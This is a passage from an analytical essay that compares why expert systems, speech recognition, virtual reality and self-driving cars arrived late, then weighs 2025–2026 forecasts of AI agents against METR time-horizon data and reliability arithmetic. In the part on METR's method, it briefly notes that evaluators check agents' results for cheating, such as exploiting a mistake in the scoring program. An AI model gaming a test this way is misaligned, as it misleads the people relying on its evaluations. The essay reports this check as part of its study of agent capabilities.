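| A cheap and good substitute already in use | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Little value until the whole thing works | Absent | Weak | Weak | Strong |
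| Dependence on things others must supply or maintain | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Limits of hardware or the human body | Absent | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Need for permission and clear liability | Weak | Absent | Absent | Weak |
| Forecasters who gain from optimism | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |

No cause is strong in all four delays, but rare cases and forecasters who gain from optimism are each strong in three. Rare cases slow a technology down, while these forecasters promise it too early, which can be enough on its own to make it late.

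### The causes that mattered most

Rare cases held back the three technologies that had to interpret input from outside. Digital's customers kept placing kinds of orders that XCON had never processed, so correcting its past mistakes hardly lowered its failure rate. Voice assistants could not handle the many requests their developers had not prepared for. For cars, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) cites the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing, although this is not unusual. Virtual reality avoided the problem because a headset mostly shows scenes that a developer has already made.

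The problem also gets more expensive to solve as a system improves. When Stefan Seltz-Axmacher closed Starsky Robotics, the driverless-truck company he co-founded, he explained that as a model gets better, it becomes harder to find situations it has not yet learned, and improving it further takes more accurate data (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). He had expected quality to improve exponentially, but costs grew exponentially instead.

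How much an error matters depends on what a correct result is worth. A car's mistake can kill somebody. A dictation mistake is harmless, but fixing one took a fast speaker perhaps 30 seconds, long enough to say about 50 more words. XCON's mistakes did little harm because people could check a diagram much faster than they could draw one, and they caught most problems before assembly. An error in a headset spoils a few seconds of a game.

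The next two rows, substitutes and dependence on others, together affect how quickly a technology spreads. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines ten generations of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips, released between 1972 and 2009. Each generation outperformed the one before, and chip makers knew this and were eager for better equipment. Even so, some generations took over quickly, some slowly and some never. Adner and Kapoor argue that a new technology spreads slowly when the products it relies on are not ready, or when the old technology still has room to improve. Their everyday example is the electric car, which needs charging stations and has to compete with petrol engines that keep getting better.

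Virtual reality had both problems, since developers were slow to write programs for it while televisions and monitors grew sharper and cheaper. Speech interfaces relied less on other companies, but most people who might have dictated could already type, and airline websites improved while telephone systems were still mishearing callers. Expert systems needed constant corrections from people who knew the products, but their substitute, the human specialist, was expensive. Self-driving cars had most of what they needed from others, such as roads and telephone networks. Their substitute is a human driver, and people who drive their own cars do it unpaid, so the large savings on wages are in taxis and trucks.

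Of the four, only self-driving cars had to work almost completely before they were worth much. A taxi that drives itself for 99% of a trip still needs a driver for the rest. Starsky tried to avoid this problem by letting its trucks drive themselves on highways while people steered them remotely at either end. Expert systems had no such threshold, and XCON was useful even while people still checked its work. A headset with one good game or a speaker that only sets timers is useful too, although much less than its maker hoped.

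Permission and liability mattered less than many people expected. Agrawal and colleagues think the lack of consistent regulation is probably the most critical barrier to self-driving cars, and counted only 19 American states with laws on testing by July 2022. Rinehart thinks people exaggerated the legal worries, because product liability law had already worked for cruise control. The robotaxi timeline supports Rinehart's view. Arizona allowed Waymo to carry the public in 2020, when Ford, Cruise and Tesla had no driverless service to offer anywhere. California acted against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 after their cars made serious mistakes.

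Liability is a bigger obstacle for cars that people own. TechInsights' *Level 4 Start-Up Funding Contrasts with OEMs Pulling Out of Level 3* (April 2026) reported that liability and limited demand were leading carmakers to retreat from systems that let the driver look away from the road.

Limits of hardware and the human body strongly contributed to the delay only for virtual reality, where wearers still find long sessions uncomfortable. Speech recognition had to wait for computing power, which Moore's *Spoken Language Technology* lists among the causes of its progress up to 2000, but it also needed better methods and more recordings.

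### Not able, not dependable, not wanted

These causes lead to three kinds of lateness. A technology may not yet be able to do the job, it may do it but not dependably, or it may do it dependably but few people want it.

For most of the time since the 2007 race, self-driving cars could drive themselves, but not dependably. They are now dependable in parts of some cities, but no company yet has one that can go anywhere a person could drive. Dictation also worked, but it was not dependable enough for good typists until deep learning. Voice assistants, by contrast, could not handle open-ended requests until developers built them on language models.

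Virtual reality headsets were too crude to work well in the 1990s, and by the 2020s they were dependable but not wanted. For expert systems, the answer depends on which promise you mean. XCON became dependable at configuring orders, but no expert system could replace experts in general. The bank that shelved its mortgage adviser apparently had a working system, but did not want it enough to reorganise around it.

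Why a technology is late affects how well anyone can forecast its arrival. When it can't yet do its job, its arrival may depend on a method nobody has found, so predicted dates are close to guesses. The speech researchers of 2003, for example, expected their statistical methods to last decades longer than they did.

When a technology can do a task but not dependably, forecasters can count its failures and watch the services that use it, and their forecasts can be quite good. Chris Urmson's 2019 forecast for robotaxis was roughly right, as was the one Paul Christiano made after losing his bet, although both had earlier been badly wrong. When a product is dependable but people don't want it, engineering progress is a poor guide to sales. A better guide is whether buyers still use the product after six months.

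### Why demonstrations mislead

People often assume a technology is reliable when they have only seen that it can work. Demonstrations encourage this because their makers choose the occasion, rehearse, and limit what can happen.

The worst demonstrations are false. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car apparently driving itself. The company's director of Autopilot software later testified that Tesla had staged it to show abilities the system lacked, such as stopping at a red light (Jin, 2023, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*). Rinehart adds that the car crashed.

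An honest video can also mislead. If a robot completes a task one time in ten, a team that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A self-driving car completing ten faultless rides in a row, with none left out, is better evidence, but a car that fails on one ride in 14 will complete ten in a row about half the time. A taxi service with that failure rate would strand thousands of people a day in a large city.

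Limiting the scope misleads because people judge machines as they judge one another. When a person does one thing well, others sensibly assume they can do related things. A doctor who prescribes correctly for ten hard cases of meningitis can also recognise a broken leg, but MYCIN, which prescribed about as well as the specialists, could not. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) describes making this assumption about machines as confusing performance with competence, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) thinks this mistake is especially relevant to the current excitement about AI.

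Live demonstrations may rely on hidden human help. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that makers of humanoid robots published videos of robots handling objects unaided, but that whenever they showed this in person, someone was controlling the robot remotely.

### When is a first step on the path?

Mitchell described four fallacies that lead people to expect AI too soon. The most relevant here is treating success at a narrow task as a first step on a continuous path to general ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The monkey does get higher, but climbing taller trees will not get it to the moon, and its climbing speed does not help anyone estimate when it will arrive.

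Amazon made a similar mistake when it expected people who set timers by voice to start shopping by voice. Others made it when they concluded from the desert races that self-driving cars would soon work in cities, although the races did train the engineers who later built Waymo's cars.

Some first steps do lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples in 2021 included a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. The coding agents of 2026 run on successors of GPT-3 with the same basic design, so that description has held up much better than the monkey comparison would suggest. Dreyfus's fallacy is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it cannot show that a particular approach will fail.

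A better test is whether developers reached each new stage by doing more of what had worked before. Expert systems did badly, because each new rule made the next one harder to add. Statistical speech recognition did better for decades, as more recordings kept lowering its error rate, but making dictation faster than typing took a different method. Passing the test for a long time is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

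Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what people find easy will be easy for a machine. XCON could choose among hundreds of components but laid out cabinets without accounting for the size of the room. Dickmanns's van could hold its lane at motorway speed in 1987, but self-driving cars still have trouble with road crews' cones in 2026. One of Mitchell's examples is now out of date, because she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now do it well.

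She also warns against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, names that assume what a program has yet to show. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He suggested "G0034" instead, so that they would have to convince themselves that it understood anything. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a commercial example. The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and does not need a body. This is relevant to robots, but the four delays give little evidence for or against it.

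### Who gains from an early date

People who sell a technology tend to predict that it will arrive sooner than other forecasters do. Among the predictions that Agrawal and colleagues collected, the median company forecast was 4.5 years for selling self-driving cars to the public and 3.5 years for running taxi or delivery services. The median in research articles and government reports was six years. Companies may have been biased, or the other forecasters may have relied on how earlier technologies spread because they lacked current data. The company forecasts came from press coverage, which probably favours bold claims.

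Financial interest cannot explain most of the error, though, because researchers with little to sell also gave dates for mass deployment, and none came true. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, 18 had fallen due, and he found that none had come true, even late. Correcting for a bias of around two years would still have left many of these forecasts badly wrong.

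Speech research also suggests that people can be too optimistic without being paid for it, as Kahneman's curriculum team was. Speech researchers were gloomy enough in 1997 to worry about their funding, and Moore and Marxer credited their respondents with "realism" in 2016, but the researchers' predicted dates still moved later.

Not every company names an early date, either. In 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help would never exist. In 2022 Amazon's Zoox said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. About three years later Zoox was carrying passengers without a driver, though only in small areas, so its forecast may have referred to something more ambitious.

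Start-ups have a stronger reason for optimism, because they run out of money if investors lose interest. Starsky spent almost two years on safety engineering and in 2019 sent a truck down nine miles of Florida highway with nobody on board. Its rivals, according to Gizmodo, focused on features such as automatic lane changes. Investors can see a lane change in a video, but not that a truck has become ten times less likely to kill somebody. According to SlashGear, Seltz-Axmacher wrote that "investors expect founders to lie to them". If investors discount every date they hear, a founder who honestly says ten years will sound like one who means twenty. Many venture funds are also due to close after about ten years, so a ten-year forecast may rule out an investment.

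Starsky's $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019, and the company closed the next year. Seltz-Axmacher had reasons to blame investors, and he acknowledged that trucking was in a recession. He also overcorrected when he wrote in March 2020 that nobody should bet a business on safe AI decision makers. Seven months later, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

### Can a high valuation make sense anyway?

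Investors may know all this and still be right to pay a high price. Brooks reported in January 2026 that Waymo had annual revenue of about $350 million and was considering a stock market listing at about $100 billion, nearly 290 times that revenue. Suppose Waymo would be worth $1 trillion if robotaxis succeeded everywhere and nothing if they failed. If success took ten years and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, $100 billion would be a fair price with a 26% chance of success. Investors could therefore reasonably buy shares even if they thought Waymo would probably fail.

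This is a good defence of the investors, but it does not make an executive's early date any more accurate. The date also matters to the investors, because if success took 15 years instead of ten, the chance needed to justify the same price would rise to 42%. A high valuation suggests that the potential return is large and worth the risk, but it is poor evidence that a technology is about to arrive. Some of the money will be lost either way. Rinehart cites an estimate that by late 2022, when Ford had already given up, companies had put at least $160 billion into autonomous vehicles.

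### Arrival by redefinition

A promise can also appear to come true because people start using its name for a narrower product, as they did with "self-driving car" and robotaxis. Brooks has followed the same change in "flying car", which used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. Companies now use it for an electric helicopter that carries passengers between fixed landing places. He expects makers of humanoid robots to replace the legs with wheels and many of the hands with simple grippers, and still call the robots humanoid.

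This need not be dishonest, since the narrower product may be useful and people need a name for what they can buy. It becomes a problem when someone counts the new product as fulfilling a forecast about the original idea, such as that families will no longer need to drive. With expert systems, the technique survived in product configurators and tax software, but its makers dropped the name, so people may instead underestimate how much of it arrived.

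Sceptics can also define terms in their own favour. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like this eight years early, but he does not fully count it, because people help the cars remotely and the drop-off points are less flexible than a human driver's. Those differences are real, but a passenger might not notice them, and anyone who had planned around 2032 would have been unprepared.

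The best way to keep a prediction from being redefined later is to write down in advance what would count. Lee and Avent did this in their 2010 bet on self-driving cars. Their test was whether a passenger could sleep on the drive between Washington and Philadelphia, so neither could later settle the bet by changing what "self-driving" meant.

### What to check for AI agents

The eight causes, put as questions about agents, are these:

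- How often do agents meet situations unlike those they trained on, and do they notice when it happens?
- What does an agent's mistake cost compared with the value of the work, and how quickly can a person find and undo it?
- Are the employees, ordinary software and outside contractors that agents would replace already cheap and good enough?
- Is an agent that finishes only part of a job worth paying for?
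- Who has to supply and maintain the documents, permissions and connections to other software that agents rely on?
- Does a shortage of computing power, or the limited time people have to check the work, restrict how much agents can do?
- Who must approve an agent's actions, and who pays when it does harm?
- What do the people forecasting the arrival of agents stand to gain, and which version of the promise are they forecasting?

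## What was promised of AI agents, and what had been delivered by late 2026?

People who promised AI agents in 2025 forecast several different things, and some worded their forecasts more carefully than listeners remembered. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A handful of useful agents at a few companies would arguably have proved him right.

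Other people shortened the idea to a slogan, "the year of agents", which the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, credits to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. The slogan does not specify what agents would have to do for it to come true. By June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Four months later, Karpathy said that agents did not work. Both may have been sincere, since Altman meant that agents could do some useful work and Karpathy meant that nobody could employ one.

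Amodei made a forecast that is easier to check. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, but he did not say whose code he meant.

The most detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and three others in April 2025. It describes the next few years almost month by month. In mid-2025, agents can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents, meanwhile, begin to change programmers' work. In 2027, AI overtakes the best human programmers and then takes over AI research. *AI 2027* presents this as one plausible path, and Kokotajlo's median date was 2028.

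The scenario forecast that by mid-2025 the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. In December 2025 the best score was still about 81%, so the forecast was at least half a year too early.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy meant his ten-year forecast as an answer to the slogan, and he preferred to speak of the decade of agents. He told Patel that agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle images and sound well enough, and could not reliably operate a computer through its screen as a person does. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning as they work. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said.

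Karpathy's best evidence came from his own programming. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT, and had found agents of little help. They were good at boilerplate, meaning code that many people have written in much the same way. But he had written his own version of the code that spreads training across several processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard version.

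Karpathy had less to support the figure of ten years. He said he had drawn on 15 years' experience of AI predictions, averaged things out, and felt that it would take a decade. thezvi replied that a decade "seems like an eternity". He argued that developers need not fix every weakness, because they can often make up for one by doing more of something else. He also suspected that Karpathy's standard for an agent was close to an AI that could do everything, and he suggested 2026 as the proper year of the agent. That moved a one-year forecast back by one year.

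Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents, the part he had tested himself. In a February 2026 post, he wrote that they had improved in December, two months after the interview. That removes his best evidence, but the post was about programming and did not cover continual learning or the rest of his list. He had never been a sceptic of AI in general. Shortly after the interview, he wrote that his dates were five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at San Francisco AI parties, but still optimistic compared with the people who dismiss AI.

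### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon is the most useful record of what agents can do, and its meaning depends on how METR measures task length. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, because four is the square root of two times eight.

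These people have not seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker. METR thinks its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

The model then gets six attempts at each task. The evaluators check the results for cheating, such as exploiting a mistake in the scoring program, and fit a logistic curve to what remains. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve gives the chance of success as

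1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever the value of *k*. Suppose *k* is 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 90% of the time on three-hour tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. Its success varied widely from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who learned which tasks were which could get much more out of it than its average success rate suggests. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do,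 so the horizon is not how long they work.

Models improved so quickly that METR kept running short of long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

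They found that public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The old trend, a doubling every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Agents passed that mark between November 2025 and February 2026, nine to twelve months early. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

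*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far these results depend on the human times. METR treats each human time as exact, although some are based on few attempts and others on guesses. It also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

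The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the rate of growth stays the same. However, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster. The rate of improvement is therefore better supported than the figure of 27 hours.

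### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 what the 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40.

She explained her reasoning in March. The best model in January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because the recent trend might have been faster.

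In February METR measured the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was convinced because the model had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although people had specified it very precisely. She guessed that by the end of the year agents would reach more than 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

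METR's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January median and far below 100. If that figure kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still within her January range. The forecast she withdrew has been more accurate so far than its replacement.

But the two forecasts were about METR's old tasks, and the 27 hours comes from new ones. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 75 hours by late November. Starting from the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval gives 33 hours. So either Opus 4.6 did not really have a 12-hour horizon, or an hour of the new tasks is harder for a model than an hour of the old ones. The second would not be surprising, since METR chose some of the new tasks because they were longer and harder. Cotra had predicted that her colleagues would struggle to keep making tasks of the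 old kind, and the change suggests she was right.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer. A team can divide a project that would take one person a year, but not an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour pieces, a group of them might handle a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, the step from 27 hours to 100 could matter more than the steps after it.

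### Work that needs judgement

The evidence is weaker outside checkable tasks. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares possible growth curves for four measures of AI ability. Progress on three of them sped up from about 2024, when developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress among these models was two to three times faster than among older ones. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on the fourth did not speed up. It also tests programming, but the model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

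In the November tests, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have still made progress on such tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful, though, so the bar is probably lower than usefulness. A design can be competent and still not be something METR's researchers would want to run. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for this kind of work.

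The difference between programming and judgement tasks is probably not just a matter of time. Programming tasks come with tests, but it takes more than a day to tell whether a new research direction was a good choice, and judges often disagree. This makes models harder to train and evaluate on judgement tasks, so their weak results there could partly result from bad tests. I think bad tests alone would not explain why none of the designs was useful.

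### What agents do in paid work

The use of agents for paid work has gone furthest at the companies that make them. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

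The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of what it achieves, however. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. That is a large speedup, but far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code. Much of the extra code may be tests, experiments and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Faster programming also does not shorten other parts of research, such as choosing what to try and waiting for results.

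In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact share.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that gives some idea of how much people gain from using a better model. Researchers randomly assigned people to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a single, easily checked task, so the gain may be smaller in work where people spend most of their time deciding what to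 do.

Freelance work is a much harder test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the instructions and files from 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Human evaluators then compared the agents' results with the freelancers' work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the projects (2.5%). Many of the others were incomplete, had damaged files or fell short of professional quality.

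The length of the projects is not enough to explain such a low score. Half of them took the freelancers more than about 11 hours. On METR's curve, again with *k* equal to 1, a model with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would succeed at about one in six 11-hour tasks, but Manus succeeded at one in 40 projects. Most of the gap probably came from the kind of work and the standard a paying client expects. The 2.5% is more than a year old and predates the improvement Karpathy noticed, so it is a poor guide to what the agents of late 2026 would score.

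In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI ability, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one employer's standard, and a model that falls short of it can still save Epoch's staff a lot of time. But people who said that an agent could do a job as a worker would were promising that it would meet an employer's standard.

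Naam (2026) offers similar evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that benchmark-based horizons are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

### Which promises came true?

The answer depends on both the kind of work and the date. The table separates checkable software work from the rest.

| Promise | Due | Checkable software work | Other work |
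| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, January 2025: the first agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Barely met on time; the large effects came in 2026 | Not met in 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Met at Anthropic; unproven for the industry | Does not apply |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: AI overtakes the best programmers, then researchers | 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
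| Karpathy, October 2025: an agent that works like an employee or intern | About 2035 | Partly met, years early | Not met |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI that works for days or weeks like a smart employee | 2027 to 2028 | Partly met | Not met |

Altman's promise is the hardest to grade. If Karpathy is right that coding agents basically began to work in December 2025, they joined the workforce in the last month of the year. Willison was already satisfied with the coding agents of October, which would put the date a few weeks earlier. Hardly anyone could have shown by the end of 2025 that agents had materially changed a company's output.

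Amodei would probably dispute that his forecast was late. In October 2025 he said it was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, and the filing shows it was true at Anthropic by September 2026. Neither is evidence about the code that banks, hospitals and carmakers write, which most people who heard him in March 2025 would have thought he meant too.

Where software can be checked, agents have gone from demonstrations to products that some companies depend on every day. Like XCON, they are dependable because people check their work, and tests also catch many of their mistakes. A model that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task is very useful when its failures are easy to spot, but otherwise it is a liability.

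The promised agent that could substitute for workers in general is still at the demonstration stage. Agents sometimes do impressive things in almost every kind of office work, but the evidence does not show them meeting an employer's ordinary standard without direction in any job outside software. In that sense they are about where self-driving cars were after the desert races, although agents are improving much faster than the cars did.

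The forecasters' dates are also moving earlier, unlike those for the older technologies. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *AI 2027* team, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all judged in November, after reading METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, that this would likely happen in 2027.

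Their argument rests on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed perhaps 80%, which Lifland and colleagues turned into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). They calculate that this puts reality five months ahead of their scenario. Three months earlier, their own model had given this a chance of less than 4%. Their forecast is not very stable, since it moved more than a year on one report, and METR had to leave some of the evidence out of that report at Anthropic's request. Even so, this team has just moved its date earlier, whereas the speech researchers and carmakers kept having to move theirs later.

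Lifland and colleagues also gave individual estimates, ranging from 35% to 65%, of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts are specific enough to check, unlike the promise of a "year of agents".

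## Will the last few errors hold agents back, as they held back cars?

Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened its driverless service to the public about six years later, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

His caution about agents comes partly from this experience. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours is at least as impressive as that ride, but it may be just as far from a product people can rely on.

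### Equal work for every nine

Karpathy calls going from a demonstration to a dependable product a "march of nines", and he told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines, with more still to go.

If he is right, a company whose product works 90% of the time but has to work 99.99% of the time has done only a quarter of the work. Customers also notice less change with each added nine, even though the engineers work as hard as ever. The first nine removes 90 failures from every 100 attempts, the second removes nine, and the third removes less than one.

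This is a rule of thumb from one project. Each nine requires engineers to remove nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Those failures get rarer and harder to find, but the engineers' data and tools also improve. In Karpathy's experience the two effects roughly cancelled out, but for Seltz-Axmacher's driverless trucks, costs grew exponentially.

### How small errors add up

Agents need each step to be very reliable because they take so many. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). At 99.9% per step it will finish about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. The same arithmetic applies to the words in a dictated sentence, but an agent's task can have many more steps than a sentence has words.

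An agent that finishes half of its 100-step tasks must get about 99.3% of the steps right, so its individual steps are already much more reliable than its completion rate suggests.

Most mistakes do not ruin a task, however. When an agent types a wrong command, the computer usually returns an error message, and the agent reads it and tries something else. The dangerous mistakes are the ones the agent does not notice, such as changing the wrong customer's record.

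### What a 27-hour horizon implies

Estimating the length of task a model completes reliably from its time horizon at 50% success requires an assumption about when it fails. The simplest is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work. An agent with a time horizon of *h* then has a 2^(−*t*/*h*) chance of finishing a task of length *t*. A model with a 27-hour horizon would finish half of its 27-hour tasks and a quarter of its 54-hour tasks.

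The table applies this to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The last column assumes the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate, November 2026 | When an eight-hour task would reach that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | Already |
| 80% | 8 hours 40 minutes | Already |
| 90% | 4 hours 6 minutes | March 2027 |
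| 99% | 23 minutes | March 2028 |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes 20 seconds | March 2029 |

On this assumption, cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, requires a time horizon about ten times as long. That takes 3.3 doublings, or almost exactly a year. Karpathy's team at Tesla took about two years for each nine, so agents would be gaining nines about twice as fast as cars did.

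At high success rates, real models do worse than a constant failure rate would imply. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, where a constant failure rate would have given 4 hours 40 minutes. Uncertainty about the 50% figure alone does not explain the gap, because even 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval Cotra gave for it, would imply about 1 hour 40 minutes at 80%.

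The same thing had happened with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would imply 44 minutes.

This is likely because failure depends on the kind of task as well as its length. A model that always fails at some kinds of task, as GPT-5 did, will fail at some short tasks too, which lowers its 80% horizon. Running the model again on those tasks will not help.

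Part of the gap may come from the measurement. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain, as ErnestScribbler showed. If some tasks labelled as one hour really take four, models will seem to fail at one-hour tasks more often than they do.

If METR's curve kept the shape it had for Opus 4.6, each additional nine of reliability would require a horizon about 78 times as long, rather than ten times. At the current doubling time, that would take nearly two years, about as long as each nine took at Tesla.

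Neither estimate is reliable above 90% success. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% gives a task length of about nine seconds, which is absurd for a model that had just built large programs. METR's test set is too small to show whether an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, by the same calculation used for deaths in self-driving cars. In January 2026 the set had 228 tasks of all lengths, and only some were of any one kind.

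### Work that somebody can check

After losing his bets in 2023, Christiano argued that it was a mistake to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it had held back driving. He thought driving was unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and what matters is avoiding mistakes in the rare hard moments. Software engineers write tests and have time to think, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements without being able to check their work.

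He accepted part of the lesson. He wrote that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and that he expected to see it throughout machine learning.

Karpathy agrees that many jobs are more forgiving than driving, but he groups professional software with driving. A mistake there can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he said it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". So he and Christiano mainly disagree about how many serious software mistakes somebody will catch in time. Ordinary bugs tend to show up in tests, which supports Christiano, but a program with a security hole can pass every test because it still does everything its users want.

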